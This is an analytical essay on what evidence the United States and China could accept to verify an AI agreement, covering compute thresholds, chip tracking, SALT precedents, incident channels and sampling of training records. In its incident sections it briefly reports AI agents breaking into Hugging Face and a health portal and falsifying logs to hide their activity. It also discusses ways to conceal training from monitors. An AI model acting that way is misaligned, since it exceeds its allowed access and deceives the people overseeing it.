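# What the United States and China Could Accept as Proof of Compliance With an AI Agreement

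## What verification is and where the United States and China stand

Verification is the process by which one party to an agreement judges whether another is keeping it. It involves collecting information, interpreting it and deciding whether it shows compliance. States that signed agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons had to work out how to do each of these, and some never managed to. The United States and China would also have to work this out for any agreement to limit or disclose their work on artificial intelligence (AI).

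The United States and China might each prefer mutual restraint to a race, but neither will rely on the other's word. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government rates mutual restraint one point above pressing ahead while its rival holds back, and rates holding back alone four points below a race between both. Restraint is then the better choice only if the government puts the chance that its rival is complying above 80 percent. Good evidence can raise its estimate that high, but a competitor's promise probably can't. A government that would rather press ahead even if it knew its rival was holding back is a harder case, because it will comply only if it expects its own cheating to be detected and penalized. Neither side can be sure which kind of government it faces, so the evidence has to be good enough for both kinds.

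### From a declaration to a response

Suppose an agreement requires each country to declare every large training run, meaning a computing job that produces or substantially improves an AI model. Verification starts when each side lists its facilities and the large jobs it ran there. The next step is monitoring, which means collecting information and can be done by satellites, sensors, records or inspectors. Analysts then interpret that information, and officials judge whether the findings amount to a violation. Finally, political leaders choose a response, which might be a private question, a demand for a visit, a suspension of their own side's obligations or withdrawal from the agreement.

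Even when the United States and China agree on the data, they may disagree about what it shows. Suppose both governments have the same sixty-day electricity record from an undeclared building in Texas and accept it as accurate. Chinese analysts read the steady load as a training run. The American operator replies that the machines were answering customers' queries around the clock. The record alone may fit both accounts, and the same problem could arise with the building in Guizhou.

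Even if the operator concedes that it was training, the two governments can disagree about whether the run was large enough that it had to be declared, and whether a company forgot to report it or Washington hid it. If the agreement has no rule for honest mistakes, the accused side will want a lenient one and the accuser a strict one, and both will have reasonable arguments.

The shared file limits what the two governments can argue, but even when they agree that a violation occurred, they may disagree about how to respond. The United States might regard a late declaration as the cure, while China might regard it as grounds for restarting work that it had stopped, particularly if it believes that the undeclared model has already given its rival a lead. Other negotiations can also affect the response, since a leader who needs a tariff deal next month may let a doubtful case go.

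### Training, compute and data centres

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how a program turns an input into an output. Training sets the weights. The developer's machines run an example through the model, measure how far the output is from the desired one, adjust every weight slightly to reduce the gap, and repeat this over trillions of words or other pieces of data. Developers usually then train the model further by having it attempt tasks and using software to score the attempts. The finished weights are a file that fits on ordinary storage drives and that anyone with access can copy. Running the finished model for users is called inference, and it can use largely the same chips as training.

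Compute means either the work that AI chips do, counted in operations (single additions or multiplications), or the chips themselves. The size of a training run in operations is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak operations per second, the fraction of that peak the run achieves, and the run's length in seconds. Many proposals for AI agreements depend on a compute threshold, an agreed number of operations above which a training run must be declared, limited or forbidden.

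Developers of large models put the chips in data centres, buildings where fast network links let thousands of processors work together on one job. These buildings need a lot of electricity and cooling. If a modern AI chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 70,000 of them use about 100 megawatts, as much as a small city.

Suppose the building in Texas drew 100 megawatts for sixty days, its 70,000 chips each have a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the agreed threshold is 10²⁶ operations. At full peak, the chips would have done about 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations, but real jobs fall well short of that. If this job achieved 40 percent of peak, it used about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and the operator should have declared it, whereas at 25 percent it used about 0.9 × 10²⁶, which is below the threshold. The operator knows the true fraction, but the analysts abroad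 have to estimate it.

Compute attracts negotiators because it is physical. Chips, buildings and power lines are hard to hide in quantity, unlike a research idea or a copied file of model weights. But a country's AI companies don't have to do their computing at home. Chinese firms have rented capacity in Southeast Asian data centres to train models on advanced American chips that they could not buy directly, according to *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, a 1 December Associated Press report carried by WPXI. In October the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that American chips would still supply about 65 percent of China's AI compute at the end of 2027, with nearly half of that share rented abroad, according to the Hong Kong outlet HK01's *黃仁勳國會作供、美國警告在華營商風險* (2026). Somewhat under a third of Chinese compute would then be in third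 countries, where a two-party agreement would give neither side a right to inspect. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on such rentals on 16 November, after the estimate was made, so the real share may be lower.

### The September dialogue and its two texts

So far, the two governments have only a proposal, which is much more modest than a threshold. On 20 September 2026, shortly before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) noted the next day, in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, that the talks left out American export controls on chips and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted. Bessent described the aim as "moving from opaque to more transparency" (quoted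 in War on the Rocks, 2026).

After Xi's summit with President Donald Trump, the White House announced the result in a fact sheet late on 25 September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the fact sheet describes a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the White House said both sides had agreed to use it.

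The passage on AI in the Chinese readout, as War on the Rocks renders it, doesn't mention a channel. It states that the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and it affirms human control over AI. In a Japanese-language report by the state news agency, Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke on 28 September of an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence, without using the American term.

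Some of these differences are only vocabulary, but others could matter to a later agreement. "Misuse and abuse" suggests people doing harm with AI, whereas an "incident" could equally be a system doing something that nobody intended, so a promise to report incidents does not clearly cover misuse and abuse. The governments also disagree about who should handle such matters. Guo wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Any later proposal for an international body to rule on doubtful evidence will face that objection.

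The dialogue is also part of the trade talks, an unusual place for a security matter. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and He, who run the trade talks, led it. This gives AI a regular place in meetings that both leaders care about, but it also ties the subject to tariffs and chips, so a dispute over either could presumably stall the dialogue.

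### An alarm line without an agreed alarm

Neither government has published a definition of an incident. In October VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, asked several American specialists what might trigger a notification. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group suggested an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. In a recent example, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Triolo's trigger, Washington would send a notice whenever an American company's agent gained unauthorised access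 to a Chinese server, while under Chan's it might send none for years.

Triolo also said that each government would first need domestic rules requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents, since it can't pass on what it doesn't know. Only then could the two governments agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Even with such an agreement, a notice would be only a declaration, because the other side would have no agreed way to check it or to learn of an incident that went unreported.

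Bessent set out the American purpose most fully on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which is the agenda item closest to verification. Two governments that test models in similar ways would have some common ground when they interpret a result, though sharing a method falls far short of letting the other side apply it.

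The channel was not working in mid-November. Just before the next summit, VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the emergency mechanism was not yet operational and that communication had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China promised more cooperation on AI in its readout, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement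 from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

On 21 November the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed the next AI dialogue for 27 November, again within the trade mechanism. No other known report gives that date. By 1 December no public account had emerged of the session or of the channel opening, so the session may have taken place quietly or been postponed. Relations had meanwhile worsened. Washington had warned American companies of growing risks in China, and Beijing had called the new curbs on rented chips "economic coercion", according to WPXI. The leaders are next expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

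### A warning line and a limit

None of these arrangements limits AI development or includes verification, such as requiring either government to count its chips, declare a training run or admit an inspector. War on the Rocks classes the September measures as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. That classification seems right, and such measures can be useful. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis carried messages during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, and it eventually led to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers of 1987. Their weakness is that a government can easily drop them. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building agreement, provides for.

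A hotline can work without verification because both sides want to avoid the accidents it exists to prevent. A limit has to hold even when one side would gain by breaking it. The Cold War record is therefore decent evidence that an AI incident channel could be useful, but rather weak evidence that the channel will develop into a limit. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support, according to VOA. He may be right about this year, but his judgement is about political will. It does not address whether the two governments could find evidence that both would accept if they wanted a limit.

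The parts of that problem come in a rough order. Negotiators first need a commitment precise enough for evidence to show whether it is being kept. Then they need to know what traces AI work leaves and how thoroughly the methods for reading those traces have been tested. The two sides must agree on what a reading means, as Washington and Moscow once had to do for the seismic signals of underground nuclear tests. They must also agree on how much certainty they need and how soon they need it. More certainty usually requires more access, which can expose military and commercial secrets. Both sides also have to trust the instruments and chips that produce the evidence, and someone has to decide the cases that remain in doubt. All of these steps depend on what Washington and Beijing will let each other see.

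## Turning a promise into something that can be checked

Two governments must agree on what compliance is before they can agree on what would prove it. A promise to "develop AI responsibly" is too vague for an inspector to check. An inspector could check a promise that no company will start a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations without thirty days' notice, because finding a run of that size without notice would show that the promise had been broken. This second promise contains a checkable claim, meaning a statement about conduct precise enough that agreed evidence could show it to be true or false.

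Some specialists on both sides now begin with this step. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western authors that the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how goals for governing the most advanced AI can become "concrete, checkable claims". They then discuss three complementary ways to verify such claims: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. They don't present any of these as ready for use. The mechanisms vary in maturity, and finding ones that both countries accept will take more research, testing and talks with officials and industry. Scher and Thiergart (2024) also organised their survey of methods, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, around three example policy goals. A goal has to come first because the same record can settle one claim and have no bearing on another.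 A log of a data centre's operations could show whether a company should have declared a run, but almost nothing about who gives orders to a missile battery.

Most checkable claims rest on a proxy, an observable fact that stands in for what the parties fear. Nobody can photograph a dangerous capability, so negotiators limit something they can photograph or count. But a state can stay within that limit while the danger grows, or exceed it without doing anything dangerous.

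### What the SALT negotiators counted

The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s. Each feared the other's nuclear warheads, but satellites could not see a warhead inside the nose of a missile. The 1972 agreement therefore limited launchers, mainly underground silos and the tubes on submarines. Satellites could see silos, as well as submarines under construction and in port. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START also authorise each side to use its national technical means (its own satellites and other remote sensors) and forbid the other to interfere with them (Scher, 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*).

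The launcher count was reliable, but it soon stopped measuring the danger. Engineers on both sides had learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. A silo holding a missile with three warheads still counted as one launcher, so both arsenals grew by thousands of warheads without either government breaking the limit.

SALT II, signed in 1979, dealt with this by adding a presumption. If a country had ever flight-tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them, whatever it actually carried. Every launcher of a type that had fired such a missile also counted as a multiple-warhead launcher. Each side could follow the other's flight tests with radar and radio receivers. At Derazhnya and Pervomaisk, two Soviet missile fields in Ukraine, the silos for single-warhead and multiple-warhead missiles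 looked much alike from above, and Moscow eventually agreed to count them all as multiple-warhead launchers.

The SALT II rule classified missiles by whether their type had been tested with several warheads, which both sides could determine, because nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a particular missile carried. The rule deliberately overcounted, to the disadvantage of the side that owned the missiles. SALT II never entered into force, but both governments said they would respect its limits, and the United States did so until 1986.

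### Declaring large training runs

If an agreement requires training runs above a compute threshold to be declared, an undeclared run above that threshold is a breach. Compute is a proxy for what the model can do, and the evidence of compute is chips, buildings, power lines and the operator's records.

Compute became the usual proxy partly because more training compute has tended to produce more capable models, and partly because it is harder to hide than data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI. It also helps that very few factories make advanced AI chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, adds that AI has to run on hardware and that specialised chips greatly outperform the rest, so control of the chips should stay relevant even if methods change. *When the world's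 at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, treats monitoring training compute as the most straightforward of the verifiable limits on advanced AI.

The two governments must also agree on which operations count toward the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and a company trains a model with 0.6 × 10²⁶, stops, and a month later resumes training from the finished weights with another 0.6 × 10²⁶. If the governments count each job separately, the company has nothing to declare. If they add up everything that went into the weights, the company must declare the second job, but any company that makes a trivial update to a very large model must declare that update too. The agreement also has to cover the stage in which a model attempts tasks and software scores the attempts. Generating those attempts is technically inference, so an operator could leave it out of the total in good faith.

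A presumption like the one in SALT II would remove some of these arguments. The parties could count any cluster able to pass the threshold within ninety days as a training cluster, whatever its owner says it is doing. With chips like those in the Texas example, running at 40 percent of peak, the rule would cover any cluster of about 32,000 chips or more. The Texas building, with 70,000, could pass the threshold in 41 days, so the operator would have to declare it even if the chips were used only to answer customers' queries. But companies would also have to declare many buildings that had never been used for training. The overcount would be much larger than it was for missiles, because a missile type tested with several warheads probably carries them, whereas an AI chip can switch between training and inference whenever its owner loads different software.

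Self-reporting doesn't replace outside verification, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). With enough access, inspectors may be able to confirm that a declared run matches the site where it took place, but a match doesn't show that there are no undeclared sites.

### Stopping large training runs

If the promise is to stop such runs altogether, a breach is easier to describe, because any run above the threshold violates the agreement, whether or not it was declared. But the choice of threshold matters much more. If it is too low, the ban stops harmless work, and if it is too high, dangerous work continues legally, whereas a badly chosen threshold for declarations produces too much or too little paperwork.

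The fullest plans for a ban come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, whose researchers think that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could cause human extinction. They are advocates, but they have also thought hard about how their own proposal could fail. A draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would create a coalition, led by the United States and China, to restrict both the scale of training and dangerous research. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how this would work. States would move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. They would check that nobody used the chips for forbidden training, but people could still use existing models.

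Barnett then describes the developments that would erode the threshold, the most predictable of which is better algorithms. Estimates of how much they reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The table applies both rates to a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today. The calculation is for sixty days of training on the same kind of chips as in the Texas example, running at 40 percent of peak and drawing 1.4 kilowatts each.

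| Yearly fall in compute needed | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 48,000 chips, 67 megawatts | 16,000 chips, 22 megawatts | 5,400 chips, 7.5 megawatts |
| Sixtyfold | 48,000 chips, 67 megawatts | 800 chips, 1.1 megawatts | 13 chips, 19 kilowatts |

After two years, the job would still need a substantial building at the lower rate but would fit in a cupboard at the higher one. Research that Scher cites found that some of the most important improvements bring different gains at small and large scales, so the real change is probably less dramatic than the bottom row shows. Dividing by sixty twice assumes that all the improvements help a tiny run as much as a huge one. Even so, within a year or two, a threshold that made sense at signing could permit what the parties meant to forbid.

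This is the same problem SALT had with launchers, except that the capability gained from each operation is growing instead of the number of warheads on each missile. SALT's negotiators had seven years between the first agreement and the one that corrected the problem. An AI agreement would need to include from the start a way to lower its threshold, and each reduction would bring more sites and more innocent work under the agreement.

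Reasoning at the time of use also weakens the threshold. Developers can make a finished model perform better by letting it reason longer on each question, and none of that reasoning counts as training. Two models with identical training totals can therefore differ a good deal in capability. If long reasoning could bring a permitted model to a dangerous level, the parties would have to monitor inference too. However, Barnett notes that reasoning on that scale may need large clusters, which would already be monitored.

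Developers can also distribute a single training job over many sites. The 70,000 chips in Texas could instead be split among seventy inconspicuous buildings, each holding 1,000 chips and drawing 1.4 megawatts. Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of any unmonitored cluster, lowering the size at which monitoring begins, or asking internet providers to look for telltale data traffic, although he expects competent cheats could disguise the traffic. Training also leaves less behind than a weapons programme does. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, so a government that trained a forbidden model and later decided to comply probably couldn't prove that it had deleted every copy.

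Harack and colleagues assume the worst on two of these points, supposing that distributed training will work with little loss of efficiency and that algorithms may improve rapidly. They still conclude that states could verify rules about computing in data centres, including AI development, after about five years of serious effort, though not today. The chips stay in buildings where the parties could install checking equipment, and cryptographic methods let an operator support a claim about a computation without revealing its contents. Satellites and spies alone would not be enough, because they show roughly how much computing a country does but very little about what it is for.

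Their conclusion is encouraging, but it covers only whether one state can check that another keeps a rule, not whether the rule still restrains anything dangerous. In 2030, two governments could perfectly verify a limit of 10²⁶ operations even if the limit no longer prevented anything dangerous.

### Stopping certain research

Better algorithms make a compute threshold less effective because they let developers train equally capable models with less compute. People who want a lasting ban therefore also want to limit the research that produces such algorithms. A breach would be doing forbidden research, which first has to be defined. Scher leaves open where to draw the line, and drawing it would be hard. An engineer who reduces the compute needed to generate a model's answers is doing ordinary commercial work, but the same improvement also reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning,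 which trains a model by trial and error.

The physical traces are also very faint. Scher cites an investigation of the algorithmic improvements behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. Around half of them took less computing to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, or about 10²¹ operations, one hundred-thousandth of the threshold used above. At 1.4 kilowatts each, eight chips draw about as much power as a home charger for an electric car. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters. This difficulty is partly offset because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A team that wants to advance the best models therefore eventually has to test its ideas at a scale that others are more likely to notice.

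Governments could monitor researchers instead of chips. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers matter to the most advanced AI, although the estimates he draws on range from thousands to tens of millions, depending on who is included. If a government recruited many of the best for a secret programme, colleagues abroad might notice their absence from conferences. This method would become less reliable as AI systems take over more of the research, because a secret project would need fewer people whose absence could be noticed.

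Scher lists 28 candidate mechanisms and sorts them by target, such as covert projects, declared companies and declared chips. Five of them discourage or prevent violations rather than detect them. The rest include resident auditors, for which he cites the inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Another is software that screens a company's code and reports only suspected violations. Inspectors would need to know that the screening covered all the code and that nobody had tricked the screening model. Authorities could also periodically test a company's models and ask about any improvement that its declared work doesn't explain.

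These mechanisms differ a lot in how likely both governments are to accept the result. An auditor approved by both sides and working in a declared laboratory could produce records that neither can easily dismiss. Whistleblowers, intercepted messages and sting operations could well be better at finding a secret project, but they produce grounds for suspicion, which the accused government will reject. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers' families and rewarding whistleblowers on the model of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. Both measures would bring witnesses forward, but they would also let Beijing or Washington describe those witnesses as paid defectors.

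A promise about specific laboratories would be easier to check than a ban on an area of knowledge. The two governments could promise that named laboratories will register their projects in advance and that their staff will work only on registered projects. Auditors could check the register against code, computing logs and interviews. This promise would cover much less than a ban, because it would not apply to an unknown team with eight chips.

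### Keeping humans in military decisions

Washington and Beijing have already made promises about human control without agreeing on what evidence would show they are keeping them. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must remain in human hands, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech news site Centrum.cz. The policy paper *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggests building on that agreement and proposes an official dialogue on the military uses of AI.

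The clearest breach would be a nuclear launch that no person had decided on, but by then verification would no longer serve its purpose. Whether anything earlier counts as a breach is open to argument. For example, a warning system might use AI to tell a president that missiles are on their way, recommend a response and leave six minutes to choose. A person would make the decision, but perhaps only by accepting the system's assessment. Evidence of human control could come from launch procedures, the wiring of command systems and the software inside them, but these are among the most closely guarded secrets.

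Physical access to computers might not help inspectors much. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an inspector without special tools can learn essentially nothing about what a computer is computing, even from the same room.

The 2024 pledge may hold anyway, since leaders rarely want to give up their own authority over nuclear weapons. It is least likely to hold if a government fears a first strike that would kill its leaders, because that government has a reason to automate retaliation and keep that secret.

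The understanding of November 2026 is broader and vaguer. Outsiders have no written text and must rely on Bessent's CNBC interview, in which he worded it in more than one way. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that picks its own target breaks the promise under the first, broader wording. Under the second, a general's approval of an offensive is enough, however many targets the software then chooses. Centrum.cz likewise asks whether approval of a whole operation would be enough or whether a commander must confirm each strike.

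The Chinese account is no more specific. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but he does not mention military decisions. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they have not yet settled which operations count as major or how much human involvement is enough.

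A more precise promise might require each side to record every strike that software proposed, who approved it, and when. If one officer approved 400 strikes in an hour, an average of nine seconds each, the parties could agree that this was too fast. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends, and such a rule would address that worry. But the army being checked would write the record itself, in wartime. It could fill in the names afterwards, and its rival would have no independent evidence to compare them with.

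For these reasons Harack and colleagues separate weapons from data centres. They rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. They see the same difficulty with other mobile devices that do sensitive work, and attribute it to both technical limits and political sensitivities. Data centres are easier to check because they stay in one place and their owners may have commercial reasons to cooperate. A drone moves, carries its own chip and can receive new software before each flight, and an inspector who learned enough to confirm that a person controls it might also learn how to defeat it. The political barrier is harder to remove than the technical one, because better instruments would not make an army willing to reveal how its weapons choose targets.

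### Reporting serious incidents

A duty to report incidents looks modest next to these, but it is the only one of the five promises for which the two governments have planned a channel. A breach would be an incident that a government knew about and didn't report. There is no published definition of an incident, so Bessent's remarks are the main guide, and they have shifted. According to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, a day after proposing alerts for threats to national security, he said that the two sides would discuss protocols so that they could "agree on what the leading AI dangers are". His examples were uncontrollable agents and non-state actors. By 10 November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described the channel as being for "serious incidents".

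*AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, contrasts this with the 1963 hotline, which worked because Washington and Moscow both understood what a nuclear incident looked like. A later Cold War agreement set an exact duty to notify. From 1988 the two governments told each other at least a day before every launch of a long-range ballistic missile, giving the planned date, launch area and impact area. If either had skipped a notice, the other's satellites would have detected the launch.

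Whether one country must notify the other would depend on how the agreement defines the trigger. In a recent case reported in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data. If the trigger were unauthorised access to a computer in the other country, Washington would not have had to notify Beijing. If it were a developer's failure to control its agent, Washington would have had to give notice, since the same kind of agent could reach a Chinese ministry next. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, whom VOA interviewed, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. That distinction is sensible for policy, but it depends on intention, which an intrusion doesn't reveal. The owner of a hacked server may see the same log entries whether the agent escaped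 from a test or an intelligence service sent it.

Silence is just as hard to interpret. It may mean that nothing happened, that a company didn't tell its government, or that the government chose not to pass the information on. Harack and colleagues rate the joint detection of computing emergencies as unverifiable today and give it only a "maybe" after five years of work.

The promise would be easiest to check if it were limited to incidents that cross the border. Each government could promise to notify the other within, say, 72 hours of learning that an AI agent run by one of its companies had entered a computer in the other's territory without permission. The affected country would then have some of the evidence itself and could detect a failure to notify without an inspection. But it still couldn't show when the other government learned of the intrusion, and the promise wouldn't cover an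 accident that stayed inside a laboratory in California or Hangzhou.

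## What evidence AI work leaves and how it could be tested

A foreign government can look for a rival's data centres without permission. To find out what the chips inside are computing, it needs the operator's help to install instruments in the building, or records from the operator that someone else can check.

### What a rival can learn from outside

On a satellite image, a data centre differs from a warehouse mainly in its cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Satellites would therefore find the 100-megawatt Texas building but might miss the seventy 1.4-megawatt buildings that could replace it.

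A power company's records show how heavily a site is being used but, as in the Texas dispute, not whether it is being used to train AI models. An operator with its own generators may not appear in those records at all.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, has catalogued the largest AI data centres from public sources, combining satellite images with building permits and company documents. The sites it found house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a government with spies and its own satellites should find a much bigger share. Epoch traced more chips to owners than to buildings, linking 15.7 million to particular companies. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips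 have no known owner. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 48,000 chips for sixty days, so even the low end of that range would be enough for several hidden runs.

A government that wanted to hide a large data center could put it underwater or underground. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater site would make sense only for concealment, because large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance. Heat sensors would find it only in very shallow or calm water. The best chance of detection is before the site starts running, since few workshops make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions. A mine is a more plausible hiding place because technicians can reach the machines, the site can generate its own power, and the construction can pass for mining.

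For these reasons Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips, which have few makers, than search for secret buildings. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory those processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that tracking each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre would be technically sufficient to keep new chips out of hidden sites, but they don't address legal and political obstacles. Such tracking would not cover chips that customers already have.

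Existing sales records are a much weaker version of such tracking. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) describes Megaspeed International, a Singapore company suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. Washington needed months to get that far even with legal power over Nvidia, which Beijing would not have. Sales records also show who bought a chip, which may not be who uses it. Megaspeed rents its computing to Chinese companies, and the American rule of 16 November now requires overseas data centres with such customers to identify their end users. Those names will go to Washington, so they won't help China check the United States.

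Insiders and intelligence agencies can reveal what a building is for, which satellites can't. Neither requires new technology. But an engineer can report a secret run only if they know about it and are willing to talk, and an agency that intercepts a message may not be able to show it to anyone without losing the source.

All of these methods become less effective as violations require less computing. A smaller site has less cooling, employs fewer people and looks more like its neighbours. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: ensuring that monitored sites comply, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips that already exist. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

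### Counting chips and accounting for their time

At a declared site, inspectors can start by counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if the host agreed. Inspectors can use the count to work out the most computing the site can do, but not how the operator uses it.

A chip could also prove its location remotely. Servers in known places would send it messages, and the chip would sign them with a private key stored inside it and send them back. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within four milliseconds can be at most 600 kilometres from the server. Anyone who extracted the key could have another computer answer in the chip's place, so existing chips would probably need better protection or an added processor.

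Once both sides accept the number of chips, the operator can keep a register of what each chip did. Inspectors verify part of the register, and both sides check whether the unverified time is long enough for a forbidden run. Over sixty days, the 70,000 chips in Texas provide 100.8 million chip-hours. A training run of 10²⁶ operations at 40 percent of the chips' peak speed takes about 69 million. If inspectors verify that the chips spent 32 million chip-hours answering customers' queries, the remaining time is too short for such a run. If the operator could train at 50 percent of peak, inspectors would have to verify a little over 45 million. Both sides therefore have to agree on how efficiently a cheat could train.

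### Checking a sample of the records

To verify those hours, inspectors need records that the operator can't change after learning which ones they will examine. The operator can commit to a record by computing its hash, a short string of characters that would differ if anyone altered the record. It gives inspectors the hash and keeps the record. When inspectors later ask for the record, they recompute the hash and check whether it matches.

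A hash can show that a record hasn't changed since it was hashed, but not that the record is true. People can write a false record from the start, and so can AI agents, as VOA reported in its coverage of the Hugging Face incident in July 2026. Inspectors therefore need to repeat some of the recorded work.

*SciCheck* (2026), a method designed for checking scientists' training runs, shows how records of AI training might be tested. The scientist divides the run into short segments and, for each one, saves the starting weights, a list of the data used, and the ending weights. After each pass through the data, the scientist combines the hashes of all these files into a single hash and publishes it on a shared ledger. A random draw then picks some segments for checking, and the scientist can delete the files for the rest to save space. The checker loads the starting weights of each chosen segment,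 repeats the training steps, and measures how far the resulting weights are from the recorded ending weights. If the scientist recorded the segment honestly, the two should match apart from small numerical differences.

The number of segments or other records to check follows from a simple formula. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the records is false. One random check then has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on a true record, and *n* checks all land on true ones with a chance of (1 − *f*)ⁿ. So the chance of catching at least one false record is

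1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1 percent of the records are false, 300 checks have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that if only 0.1 percent are false, inspectors need about 3,200 checks for a 96 percent chance. As long as the sample is a small share of the records, the total number hardly matters, so inspectors need about as many checks for a billion records as for a million.

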